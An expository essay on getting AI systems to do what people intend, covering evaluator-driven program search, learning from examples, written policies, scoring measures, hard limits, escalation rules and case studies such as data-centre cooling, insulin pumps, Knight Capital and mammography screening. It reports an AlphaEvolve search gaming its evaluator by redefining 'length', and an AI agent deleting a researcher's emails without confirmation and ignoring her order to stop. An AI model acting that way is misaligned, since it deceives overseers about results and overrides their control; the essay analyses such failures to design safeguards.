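In program sketching, which Armando Solar-Lezama set out in *Program Synthesis by Sketching* (2008), a programmer writes most of a program and leaves holes for the computer to fill. In a trivial example, the programmer wants code that doubles a number, writes "x times ?", and specifies that the result must always equal x plus x. The computer starts with one test input, x = 0. Any number in the hole works for zero, so it might guess 5. A checking program then looks for an input where the guess fails and finds x = 1, which gives 5 instead of 2. The computer adds that input to its tests and looks for a number that works for both. Only 2 does,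 and the checker finds no input where it fails, so the search ends.

The programmer chose the structure and defined what counts as correct, and the machine worked out a detail that people find tedious. Real sketches have holes in much harder places, such as code that shuffles individual bits. But the method needs an exact specification, and the search gets harder as the holes get larger.

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, replaced the exact solver with a language model that proposes code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024). One of its problems came from a grid on which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. The aim is to choose as many points as possible without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, far too many to try every combination. The search went like this:

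1. People wrote an evaluator, which counts the chosen points and rejects any set with three in a line.
2. They also wrote a skeleton program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. They left one function for the machine to improve, the one that gives each point its priority.
3. FunSearch put some of the better versions of that function into a prompt, and the language model wrote a new version.
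4. The evaluator ran the new program and scored it. FunSearch discarded programs that crashed or broke the rules.
5. It stored good versions in several separate groups, so that one early success wouldn't dominate the search, and went back to step 3.

The search found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known set had 496. Anyone can check that no three of the points lie on a line, so nobody had to read the failed attempts or trust the language model.

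Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a more general system based on the same principle. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator, and marks which code the system may change. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop in which AlphaEvolve generates changes, compiles and scores them, and returns only the top-ranked correct programs to its store.

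The system has produced useful engineering as well as mathematics. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that the system sped up one operation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Buntz (2025) reports in *Research & Development World* a 0.7% gain in the working capacity of Google's data centres. When AlphaEvolve proposed a change to a chip's arithmetic circuit, the chip's designers checked that the change was correct before accepting it.

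A computer can score answers to all of these problems easily and often, but it usually can't do the same for a refund decision. The desk could measure how long each reply took, but no program can tell for certain whether a customer received an empty box. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, a 2026 report on using AlphaEvolve in algebraic geometry, concludes that "correctness is inseparable from the specification of the scoring function". The search can raise the score at the expense of anything the evaluator doesn't measure.

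### Teaching by example

Many people can recognise a right answer without being able to write a rule for it. Excel's Flash Fill, based on a method Sumit Gulwani published in 2011, needs only example answers from the user. If a column contains full names and a user types "A. Lopez" next to "Ana Lopez", the software searches for short text-handling programs that turn the full name into the shortened one, ranks them and applies the best to the rest of the column.

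One example usually fits several programs. "First initial plus last word" and "first initial plus everything after the first space" both give "A. Lopez", but the first turns "Mary Ann Smith" into "M. Smith" and the second turns it into "M. Ann Smith". The software can discard the wrong program if the user corrects that row, but the mistake stays if it is in row 4,000 and nobody scrolls that far. Programming by example suits jobs where a person can see at a glance whether the result is right, and where unusual cases are easy to find.

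In active learning, the system chooses which examples to ask about. Suppose the refund desk's manager accepts late returns up to some limit between 0 and 63 days but has never written the limit down. If the system first asks about a return that is 32 days late, either answer rules out half of the 64 possible limits. Five more questions, each halving the limits that remain, identify the exact one. Asking about returns at random would usually take dozens of questions.

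Real decisions rarely depend on a single number, so a common approach is to ask a person about the cases where the model is least certain. This saves labelling effort but misses mistakes the model is confident about. If the model has wrongly learned that everyone who returns headphones is cheating, it will be confident about those returns and won't flag them for the manager. The cases it flags are also unusually difficult, so the manager's answers can't be used to estimate how often the system is wrong overall.

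### A written policy with labelled examples

Written rules and examples can correct each other. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to combine them. Experts write a policy on what users may post, then pick a small set of posts and label each one according to the policy. The model reads the policy and labels the same posts without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model to explain its label, look for ambiguity in the policy and rewrite it. They repeat this until satisfied with the result.

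The refund desk could do the same. Suppose its policy is to "refund goods that arrive damaged", and an expert labels 50 past requests. The model grants a refund for a working kettle that came in a dented box, a request the expert had labeled as a refusal. The model cites the word "damaged" in its explanation, and the expert sees that the policy doesn't specify whether packaging counts. Adding a sentence to the policy fixes this for every later request, while overriding the decision would have corrected only this one.

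OpenAI reported that this process could cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. It also found that GPT-4 labelled posts about as well as human moderators with light training, but less well than experienced ones. In 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that read a developer's own policy each time they classify something, so the developer can change the rules without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the new models take more time and computing power. Written policies therefore suit rules that change often or harms that don't have many examples yet, while a trained classifier may be worth building when the rule is stable and there is a large archive of good decisions to train on.

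A small reference set can leave out kinds of request that come up often. If one kind makes up 1% of the refund desk's work, it comes up 100 times a week, yet the chance that 50 randomly chosen requests include none of that kind is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Experts should therefore choose some examples because they are difficult. They should also keep some labelled requests out of the revision process, because repeated rewriting can fit the policy too closely to the original 50.

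### Finding out what you want by grading

The method above assumes that experts' labels stay consistent while they fix the policy, but *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that people's standards often change as they label. In the study, nine practitioners used a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's output, and graded outputs to show the tool what they wanted. As they graded, they added criteria when they saw kinds of mistakes they hadn't imagined, and reinterpreted criteria they already had. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out some of those criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting change in standards criteria drift.

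Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve develop their goals in a similar way. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 of them through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Most began with a brief description of the problem, let an assistant draft the starting program and evaluator, and then corrected the draft. One deliberately avoided thinking too hard at the start because it was easier to correct the assistant's guess. The mathematicians typically ran short trials and changed the setup after seeing the results, before starting a search lasting several days.

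In one exchange, a mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few flat slices as possible, but didn't know how to score progress towards that goal. The evaluator counted only the slices, so its scores didn't show whether a solution with six was close to one with five. The mathematician asked about giving partial scores to solutions that cut most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. Bäuerle's team proposed a heavy penalty for missed edges, which would let the search explore while favouring complete solutions.

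Both studies are small, and Bäuerle and colleagues observed their own company's product without a comparison group. Still, both are evidence against trying to finish the instructions before work begins. The time set aside for instructing a system should allow for looking at early results and starting again.

Drift also makes old labels unreliable. If the refund expert decides at request 40 that a crushed gift box counts as damage after all, the first 39 labels need rechecking. Some changes may also make the labels worse, because a tired expert may get used to the system's mistakes. The shop can test for this by mixing a few early requests back in and asking the expert to explain any label that changes.

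### A few human judgements and many competing models

In the essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to handle tasks that are too important to leave to a single model but too large for people to label more than a tiny fraction of the cases. AI models do most of the work in an open competition, and people carefully judge a small number of cases to determine which models' answers to use. One attraction is that nobody has to trust a particular model, or even know how it works.

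Deep Funding applied the idea to dividing money among the open-source projects that Ethereum depends on. Comparing every pair of 100 projects would take 4,950 judgements. Jurors compare only some of the pairs, estimating which project contributed more and by what factor. Anyone may enter a model that assigns every project a share of the credit. The organisers score the models against the jurors' answers and use the best-fitting combination to set the final shares.

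Suppose a juror judges that project A contributed four times as much as project B. A model that gives A 8% of the money and B 2% matches this exactly, while one that gives them 4% and 2% has a ratio of two. The scoring rule squares the difference between the logarithms of the juror's ratio and the model's, which gives the second model an error of (ln 4 − ln 2)² ≈ 0.48. Because the rule uses ratios, it can penalize errors on small projects as strictly as on large ones.

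The trials were contests to predict jurors' comparisons, so a good score doesn't show that the jurors were right. Few people can say whether a compression library matters three times as much as a testing tool, and jurors who don't know may favour the name they recognise. A model that learned this bias would score well and apply it to thousands of projects that no juror looked at.

Jurors can also contradict each other. If one says A is worth three times B, another says B is worth three times C, and a third says A is worth only twice C, no set of shares can satisfy all of them. And when many models are scored on few comparisons, some will fit by luck, so the organisers need to withhold some judgements from the entrants. The arrangement seems to work best when people can make a single comparison well but can't make thousands, and it depends on choosing jurors who know the subject.

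MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* reports a 2025 post in which Buterin complained about efforts to make AI as "agentic" as possible. He wrote that more opportunities for human input improve the output and are "better for safety". The experiments with editable plans only partly support this, since more control didn't reliably improve results.

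### When the measure rewards the wrong thing

A system that searches hard for a high score will find unintended ways to get one. AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluator, but one mathematician studied by Bäuerle and colleagues found that it had created a new kind of list with a different definition of "length", so the evaluator measured the wrong thing. Another said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The team added an AI critic that looks for known loopholes before a search starts. The critic caught many common ones, but others still emerged during the searches.

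A measure can do as much damage when the system follows it honestly. Suppose 8,000 of the refund desk's 10,000 weekly requests deserve a refund and 2,000 don't. Customers have complained about slow replies, so the shop lets an AI redesign the procedure and scores each version by how quickly it closes requests. The fastest version skips the delivery records and grants every request on arrival. Its 2,000 errors cost $100,000 a week at $50 each, compared with $15,000 for the old procedure's 300 errors. A version that refuses every request on arrival is just as fast and gets the same score, but its 8,000 errors cost $400,000 a week.

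The shop might try to fix the measure by penalising requests that customers reopen. A system that refuses everything would then score badly, since people with a good claim will write back. But granting everything would look perfect, because a customer with an undeserved refund has no reason to complain.

The shop would do better to score each version by what it costs the shop, including the cost of delay. If each hour a customer waits costs ten cents in goodwill and the old procedure takes six hours on average, its delays cost 10,000 × 6 × $0.10 = $6,000 a week, which brings its total to $21,000. Granting every request still costs $100,000. To use this score, the shop needs a person to check a sample of each version's decisions, because an undeserved refund would appear in the system's own records as a request closed quickly.

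With the better measure, the AI can find real improvements. A version that drops one slow check, closes requests in two hours and makes 50 more errors would cost $2,000 in delays and $17,500 in errors, or $19,500 in all. But if an hour's delay costs less than 6.25 cents, the shop should keep the slow check.

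## Setting limits on what the system may do alone

Even with a clear policy and a good measure, a system will sometimes do what its instructions forbid. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

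Her request was only an instruction to the AI model, and nothing outside the model enforced it. A hard limit is a restriction enforced outside the model, so the model cannot override it. If her mail program had required her to click to approve every deletion, the agent could not have deleted any messages without her approval.

The refund desk could tell its AI never to refund more than $200, or it could set the payment software to reject any refund above $200. In most weeks the results would be the same. But if a customer writes that a manager has already approved $5,000 and the AI believes it, the instruction fails, while the payment software, which never reads the message, still rejects the refund. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* between the action a model selects and the permission the system finally exercises.

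A hard limit works only if the code enforcing it can recognise a forbidden action. Code can easily check whether a refund exceeds $200, but recognising "anything that deletes data" across hundreds of tools is much harder. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to label what each tool can do. In a simulated ban on each type of action, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because many of the wrong labels had been assigned with high confidence. Yan concluded that such labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

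### Kinds of limit

Different limits contain different kinds of failure, so most systems need several:

| Limit | What it prevents | At the refund desk | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed range | A single extreme action | No refund above $200 or the price paid | Thousands of wrong refunds of $50 |
| Spending or rate cap | Small actions that add up to a large loss | At most $75,000 in refunds a day | Errors that stay under the cap |
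| Reversible actions first | Permanent harm from a mistake that someone notices in time | Hold each payment until the next morning | Mistakes that nobody notices |
| Restricted access | Use of data or tools the job doesn't need | The AI can read orders but can't change bank details | Misuse of the access it has |
| Automatic shutdown | A fault that continues while people look for the cause | Stop payments if refunds reach $8,000 in an hour | Slow faults |
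| Safe fallback | Harm caused by the shutdown itself | Requests wait for clerks | A backlog too large for the clerks |

Choosing which tools an AI system gets is one way to limit its access. Chen and colleagues note that an agent using a mouse and keyboard can misclick, while a direct software command is often easier to log but can do far more at once. A shop limits its AI more tightly by giving it a command that refunds one order than by giving it a login to the whole payment system.

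Which fallback is safe depends on the process. A refund can wait until Monday, but a data centre still needs cooling when its AI controller shuts down.

### Data-centre cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI lab DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. They learned some better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling across more equipment, but told its developers that it took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe its successor, which changes the settings itself. Every five minutes:

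1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The system discards actions it has little confidence in and actions that would break the operators' safety constraints. It picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest.
4. It sends the instructions to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

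The confidence test and the double check are two of eight safeguards. The others are continuous monitoring for broken constraints, constant communication between the AI and the site, automatic failover to a neutral state, a smooth transfer during failovers, conventional rules that can take over the cooling, and a human override. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the on-site rules then run the plant as before.

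The operators moved from being in the loop in 2016 to being on the loop by 2018, but they still set the boundaries, so this is delegated execution. Gamble and Gao report that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began, and about 30% better nine months later. Google had confined the AI to a narrower operating range, giving up some savings for reliability, and planned to widen that range as the technology matured. Because the comparison is with past performance, other changes at the sites could account for part of the gain.

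Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) later made a better comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, testing a similar system at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, they alternated daily between the AI and the existing rule-based controller, and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. Cooling used about 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that these were two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

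Luo and colleagues had to satisfy 59 constraints on the AI's actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. Software can keep a setting in range by never sending one outside it, but it can't guarantee the water temperature an hour later, which also depends on the weather and the number of people in the building. For the sensor constraints, the AI relied on predictions with a margin for uncertainty. Suppose the water must stay at or below 50°F. If several neural networks predict 49°F on average, with a standard deviation of 2°F, then adding one standard deviation gives 51°F and the system discards the action. With a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the total is 49.5°F and the action remains an option. The AI met the sensor constraints most of the time, about as often as the old controller did.

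A refund desk can likewise enforce a limit of $200 per refund, but it can only predict and check whether every honest customer gets paid.

Writing the limits took a lot of work. Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but struggled to list every constraint beforehand in a form the software could use. Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that the old controller broke them too. The engineers had to ask the managers again which constraints were necessary, which suggests that limits, like instructions, need a trial period.

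### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin from injections or a pump. Too little leaves their blood glucose high, which damages the body over years, and too much can make it dangerously low within hours. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the pump's dose every few minutes. The user sets a target and tells the system about meals and exercise. The system is usually called a hybrid closed loop because the user still supplies this information.

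*New closed-loop insulin systems*, a review, describes a six-month randomised trial of one, Control-IQ, in 168 people aged 14 and over. The researchers gave 112 of them the closed loop and the other 56 a pump and glucose sensor without that automation. The main measure was time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. It rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the control group. The closed-loop group also spent less time with low glucose, so the gain didn't come from giving more insulin and accepting more lows.

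Results since then have been similar. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* combined 37 randomised trials published up to April 2025 and found an average time in range of 70.8% in trials of adults and 64.1% in trials where the average age was under 18.

A meal announcement informs the algorithm before its sensor can detect a rise in glucose. Insulin from a pump acts slowly, so a system that waits for that rise responds late. But announcing every meal is a burden. In *Fully closed-loop systems*, Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) note that many users, especially younger ones, find it hard to enter doses consistently and estimate carbohydrates accurately. As of January 2026, they knew of no commercial system cleared by regulators to work without meal announcements, though some users of open-source systems had already stopped making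 them.

*Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 73 adults. All used an open-source system and announced their meals for 12 weeks. For the next 12 weeks, 36 stopped announcing meals and 37 continued. At the end, time in range was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. Adjusted for each group's starting level, the difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.7, so stopping could plausibly reduce time in range by as much as an hour and a half a day.

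A smaller trial of a new commercial algorithm, MiniMed Vivera, found a larger drop in time in range. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that 24 adults had a time in range of 82.3% during three weeks of announcing every meal, 73.8% during three weeks of announcing none, and 76.7% during three weeks of announcing meals when they felt like it. Dangerously low glucose remained rare. These people already managed their diabetes very well, with about 83% of time in range beforehand, so their time in range had further to fall than that of Wilkinson's participants. The trial also had no separate control group.

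The trials suggest that the algorithm can handle an unannounced meal safely but does somewhat better when the user announces it. A designer can therefore make announcements optional and let each person decide whether an extra hour or two in range is worth the effort. The user still has other work. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that current systems still rely on announcements of exercise as well as meals. Lal and colleagues add that users of a system without meal announcements must still deal with equipment failures, since the algorithm has no data to act on if the sensor drops out and cannot deliver insulin if the pump comes loose.

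Dose limits also involve a compromise. According to Bellini, clinicians familiar with another system, twiist, say that raising its maximum background rate of insulin lets it correct high glucose quickly, even in people who rarely dose for meals. A lower maximum would give more protection if a faulty sensor reported a false high, but would slow the response to real highs.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, had position limits too, but its most important one wasn't connected to anything that could stop a trade. On August 1, 2012, its automated order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the SEC, the American securities regulator, begins its account with code that Knight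 had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

The old code had a counter that stopped it from sending orders once it had filled the customer's request. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it ran the old code and kept sending orders without counting. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

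People were on the loop the whole time. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior employees saw on a monitoring screen that a large position was building up. The screen didn't display the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and had no connection to the controls for sending orders. Staff then tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working, which made things worse because those servers began running the old code too.

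A cap on Knight's total position that automatically blocked further orders would have stopped this. The account where the unwanted shares piled up already had a $2 million limit, but it relied on people to check it. If the $6.65 billion in positions built up evenly over 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic $2 million limit would have taken effect within the first second. Even if the shutdown had taken ten seconds, Knight would have held only about $25 million in unwanted positions and, at the same loss rate of roughly 7%, would have lost $1.7 million.

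A strict $2 million cap might have halted legitimate trading because the account held other kinds of positions, and Knight would also have had to count orders already on their way to the exchanges. A simpler check could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, it listed both controls among those Knight lacked.

A second technician could have caught the missed server, as the SEC pointed out. But a firm can't foresee every fault, and a cap works whatever the cause. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices. The firm changed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

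### When users write the rules

People who let an AI agent handle their email and shopping may have to set its limits themselves, without engineers like Knight's to build them. Yan tested how well people do this. In August 2026, 113 American adults who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

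One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For another group, of 44, an AI reviewer let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven overreaching ones. The last group, of 35, set four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule allowed the assistant to go ahead, required it to ask first, or prohibited the action. The software enforced these rules, and actions outside the four categories ran automatically.

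| Permission design | Overreach blocked | Requests for approval | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI reviewer refers some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User writes standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1. They blocked 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer, but this difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Necessary actions nearly always went ahead in all three groups. The rules reduced interruptions, but people spent much of the time saved writing them.

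The rules gave weak protection mainly because most of them only required the assistant to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant attempted 245 overreaching actions in this group, seven for each person. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The assistant asked participants about the other 199, and they approved 133, which made up 90% of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

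The broad categories were part of the problem. A single rule on deletion covered both a promotional email the user wanted deleted and the timesheet they had never mentioned, so "never" would have blocked useful work and "allow" would have permitted harm. A limit on the size of each payment wouldn't have helped either, because the ride the user wanted cost $35 and the unrequested travel insurance cost only $12. But broad categories don't explain the rules on private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know which actions would come up, and "ask" probably seemed careful.

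The high approval rate among people with rules is harder to explain. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people asked to approve every action and 46% in the group with the AI reviewer. Part of this gap may come from who was asked, since anyone who had chosen "never" for private information wasn't asked about it. That can't explain the lower blocking rate, though, because that rate includes automatic blocks. Perhaps having rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't collect their reasons. Some people also changed their minds. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the day began that the assistant should never do such a thing but had then set the rule to "ask", and participants approved the request in 24 of those cases.

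The participants had no real money or messages at stake, and the study took about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended. Among those assigned at random, the gap between the rules group and the case-by-case approval group was 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the study doesn't show that writing one's own rules is harmful in itself. All three groups reported high levels of control, though, which shows that people can feel protected when they aren't.

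Yan suggests that software turn repeated approvals into narrow rules, for example offering to allow all messages to one person while still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, the software could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel. An interface could also show people examples of what the "ask" option will send back to them before they choose it.

### Caps for the refund desk

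The refund desk can choose its caps by starting from the totals for an ordinary day. If 8,000 of its 10,000 weekly requests deserve a refund, and the AI wrongly grants 200 and wrongly refuses 100, it grants 8,100 a week, or about 1,157 a day. At an average of $50 each, those refunds total about $57,900 a day. The AI also refuses about 271 requests a day.

With only a $200 ceiling on each refund, an AI that paid the maximum on every request would pay out 1,429 × $200, or about $286,000, in a day. If a fault made it pay the same requests repeatedly, as Knight's router repeated its orders, the loss would have no ceiling at all. So the shop adds three more hard limits in the payment and messaging software:

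- The AI can refund each purchase only once, and never for more than the customer paid.
- It can pay out at most $75,000 a day, about 30% more than usual.
- It can refuse at most 350 requests a day, because a spending cap does nothing for honest customers whom it turns away.

In the worst case, the full $75,000 goes to people who shouldn't have it and all 350 refusals are wrong. At $50 per wrongful refusal, the shop would lose $75,000 + (350 × $50) = $92,500 that day, compared with about $2,100 a day from the AI's ordinary errors. The shop can decide beforehand whether it could survive such a loss. After reaching a cap, the AI should stay off until a person has checked what happened, so that the same loss doesn't recur the next morning.

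The hourly limit stops a fast fault after $8,000 in payments instead of $75,000. It doesn't change the worst case, since a slow fault could stay under the limit all day.

Caps this close to normal will sometimes stop the AI when nothing is wrong. If requests double after Christmas, the AI will reach both daily caps with about 814 justified grants and 193 refusals still to make. Clerks will then review those roughly 1,000 requests at $2 each, which costs the shop about $2,000, plus some delay for the customers. Doubling both caps would avoid this cost but raise the worst possible daily loss to $185,000.

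## Deciding when the system should stop and ask

The refund desk's daily caps stop the AI when its totals look wrong, but on an ordinary day its errors don't push the totals over the caps. To catch some of those errors, the desk needs escalation, where the system hands a case or a question to a person. Having clerks review every request would cost more than the errors do, so the desk needs a rule for choosing which requests to escalate.

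### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost if it prevents a larger loss on average. Let p be the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, and L the loss if nobody corrects it. Let d be the detection rate, the share of errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. Reviewing a case saves L only if the AI was wrong and the reviewer notices, so the average saving is p × d × L. The desk should therefore send a request to a clerk when

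p × d × L > c

An error costs the desk $50 and a review costs $2. If a request has probability p of containing an error and clerks catch 90% of errors, a review saves an average of p × 0.9 × $50, or p × $45. That is more than the $2 cost when p is above about 4.4%. The average request has a 3% chance of error, so reviewing it saves only $1.35.

Suppose the AI also gives each request a risk score, and the 1,000 riskiest requests of the week contain 180 of the 300 errors. Clerks who review those 1,000 catch 162 errors and miss 18. The other 120 errors are in requests nobody reviews.

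| Requests reviewed | Cost of reviews | Errors left | Cost of errors | Weekly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 300 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| All 10,000 | $20,000 | 30 | $1,500 | $21,500 |
| The 1,000 riskiest | $2,000 | 138 | $6,900 | $8,900 |

The saving depends on the scores. If clerks reviewed 1,000 requests at random, they would find about 27 errors and save $1,350, but the work would cost $2,000. The desk should work down the list until it reaches requests with a 4.4% chance of error, which may take more or fewer than 1,000 reviews.

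The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a wrong decision about a coat would cost $200, a clerk should review the request once the chance of error reaches 1.1%, but a request about a $10 mug needs review only above 22%. A system that escalates its least certain decisions, regardless of the potential loss, will send people too many low-value requests.

The formula leaves out the harm that reviewers do when they overturn correct decisions. If clerks wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions they see, the threshold rises from 4.4% to 5.5%. If they reverse 5%, it rises to 9.5%.

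### Learning whom to ask

C. K. Chow worked out an early version of this rule for machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's reject rule, a machine should refuse to classify a character when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of a refusal divided by the cost of an error. For the refund desk, that threshold is $2 ÷ $50, or 4%. It is slightly lower than 4.4% because Chow's rule leaves out the chance that the person will miss the error too.

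People are also better at some cases than others. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of claims about both damaged goods and missing parcels, while a clerk who decides from scratch is wrong on 2% of the damaged-goods claims and 12% of the missing-parcel claims. Giving the clerk 100 damaged-goods claims costs $200 and prevents eight errors, worth $400, but giving the clerk 100 missing-parcel claims costs the same and adds two errors. Under Chow's rule, the clerk would get both kinds, because the AI's 10% error rate is above the 4% threshold.

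Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes the person's strengths into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed how to train a classifier that makes decisions together with a rejector that chooses which cases go to the expert. The training data are past cases with the right answer and the expert's decision. In effect, "defer" becomes one more answer the system can give, with a small penalty on cases like those the expert got right and a large one on cases like those the expert got wrong. They proved that their training objective is consistent, which means that with enough data and a flexible enough model it leads to the best possible division of cases.

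A real desk may not have the data needed, which includes many past cases where someone later established the right answer. A record of one clerk's decisions also may not describe the clerk who takes over next. Researchers are still working on how to handle such changes, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

### When the system's confidence is wrong

These rules depend on a good estimate of p. A system's confidence is well calibrated if, among the cases it rates as 5% likely to be wrong, about 5% really are. Suppose the AI rates its decisions on 400 headphone returns a week as 1% likely to be wrong, but the true figure is 10%. The desk doesn't review them because 1% is below the threshold. Reviewing them would cost $800 and catch 36 errors worth $1,800, so the desk loses $1,000 a week by skipping the review.

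Too little confidence is expensive as well. If the AI estimates a 6% chance of error on each of 2,000 easy requests when the true rate is 1%, having clerks review them will cost $4,000 and catch 18 errors that would have cost $900.

Some calibration errors matter less if the desk reviews a fixed number of requests. If every score is half what it should be, the 1,000 riskiest requests are still the same ones, but a 4.4% threshold would miss many that deserve review. The headphone error is harmful under either method because it puts risky requests near the bottom of the list. To find such errors, the desk has to check a random sample of requests, including ones the AI was sure about, and compare the actual error rate with the predicted one.

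### Sorting mammograms

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were supposed to examine the scan without the marks first.

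The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the workload and detection results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

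| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main test was interval cancers, because extra detections at screening might include cancers that would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, 0.65 to 1.18, rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit, but doesn't establish that the AI reduced interval cancers.

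The sorting could save so much work because most of the cancers were in a small group of high-scoring scans. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, analysed the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, 7% of scans scored 10, and these held 208 of the 244 cancers found. The 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7 held six. Without the sorting, a second radiologist would have had to reread all 30,464 for cancers the first had missed.

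At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, reading those scans even once took radiologists about 100 hours for each of the six cancers. A health service may still think this worthwhile, since L is very large when the error is a missed cancer. At least one radiologist read every woman's scan in the trial, so the results don't show what would happen if the AI cleared low-risk scans by itself.

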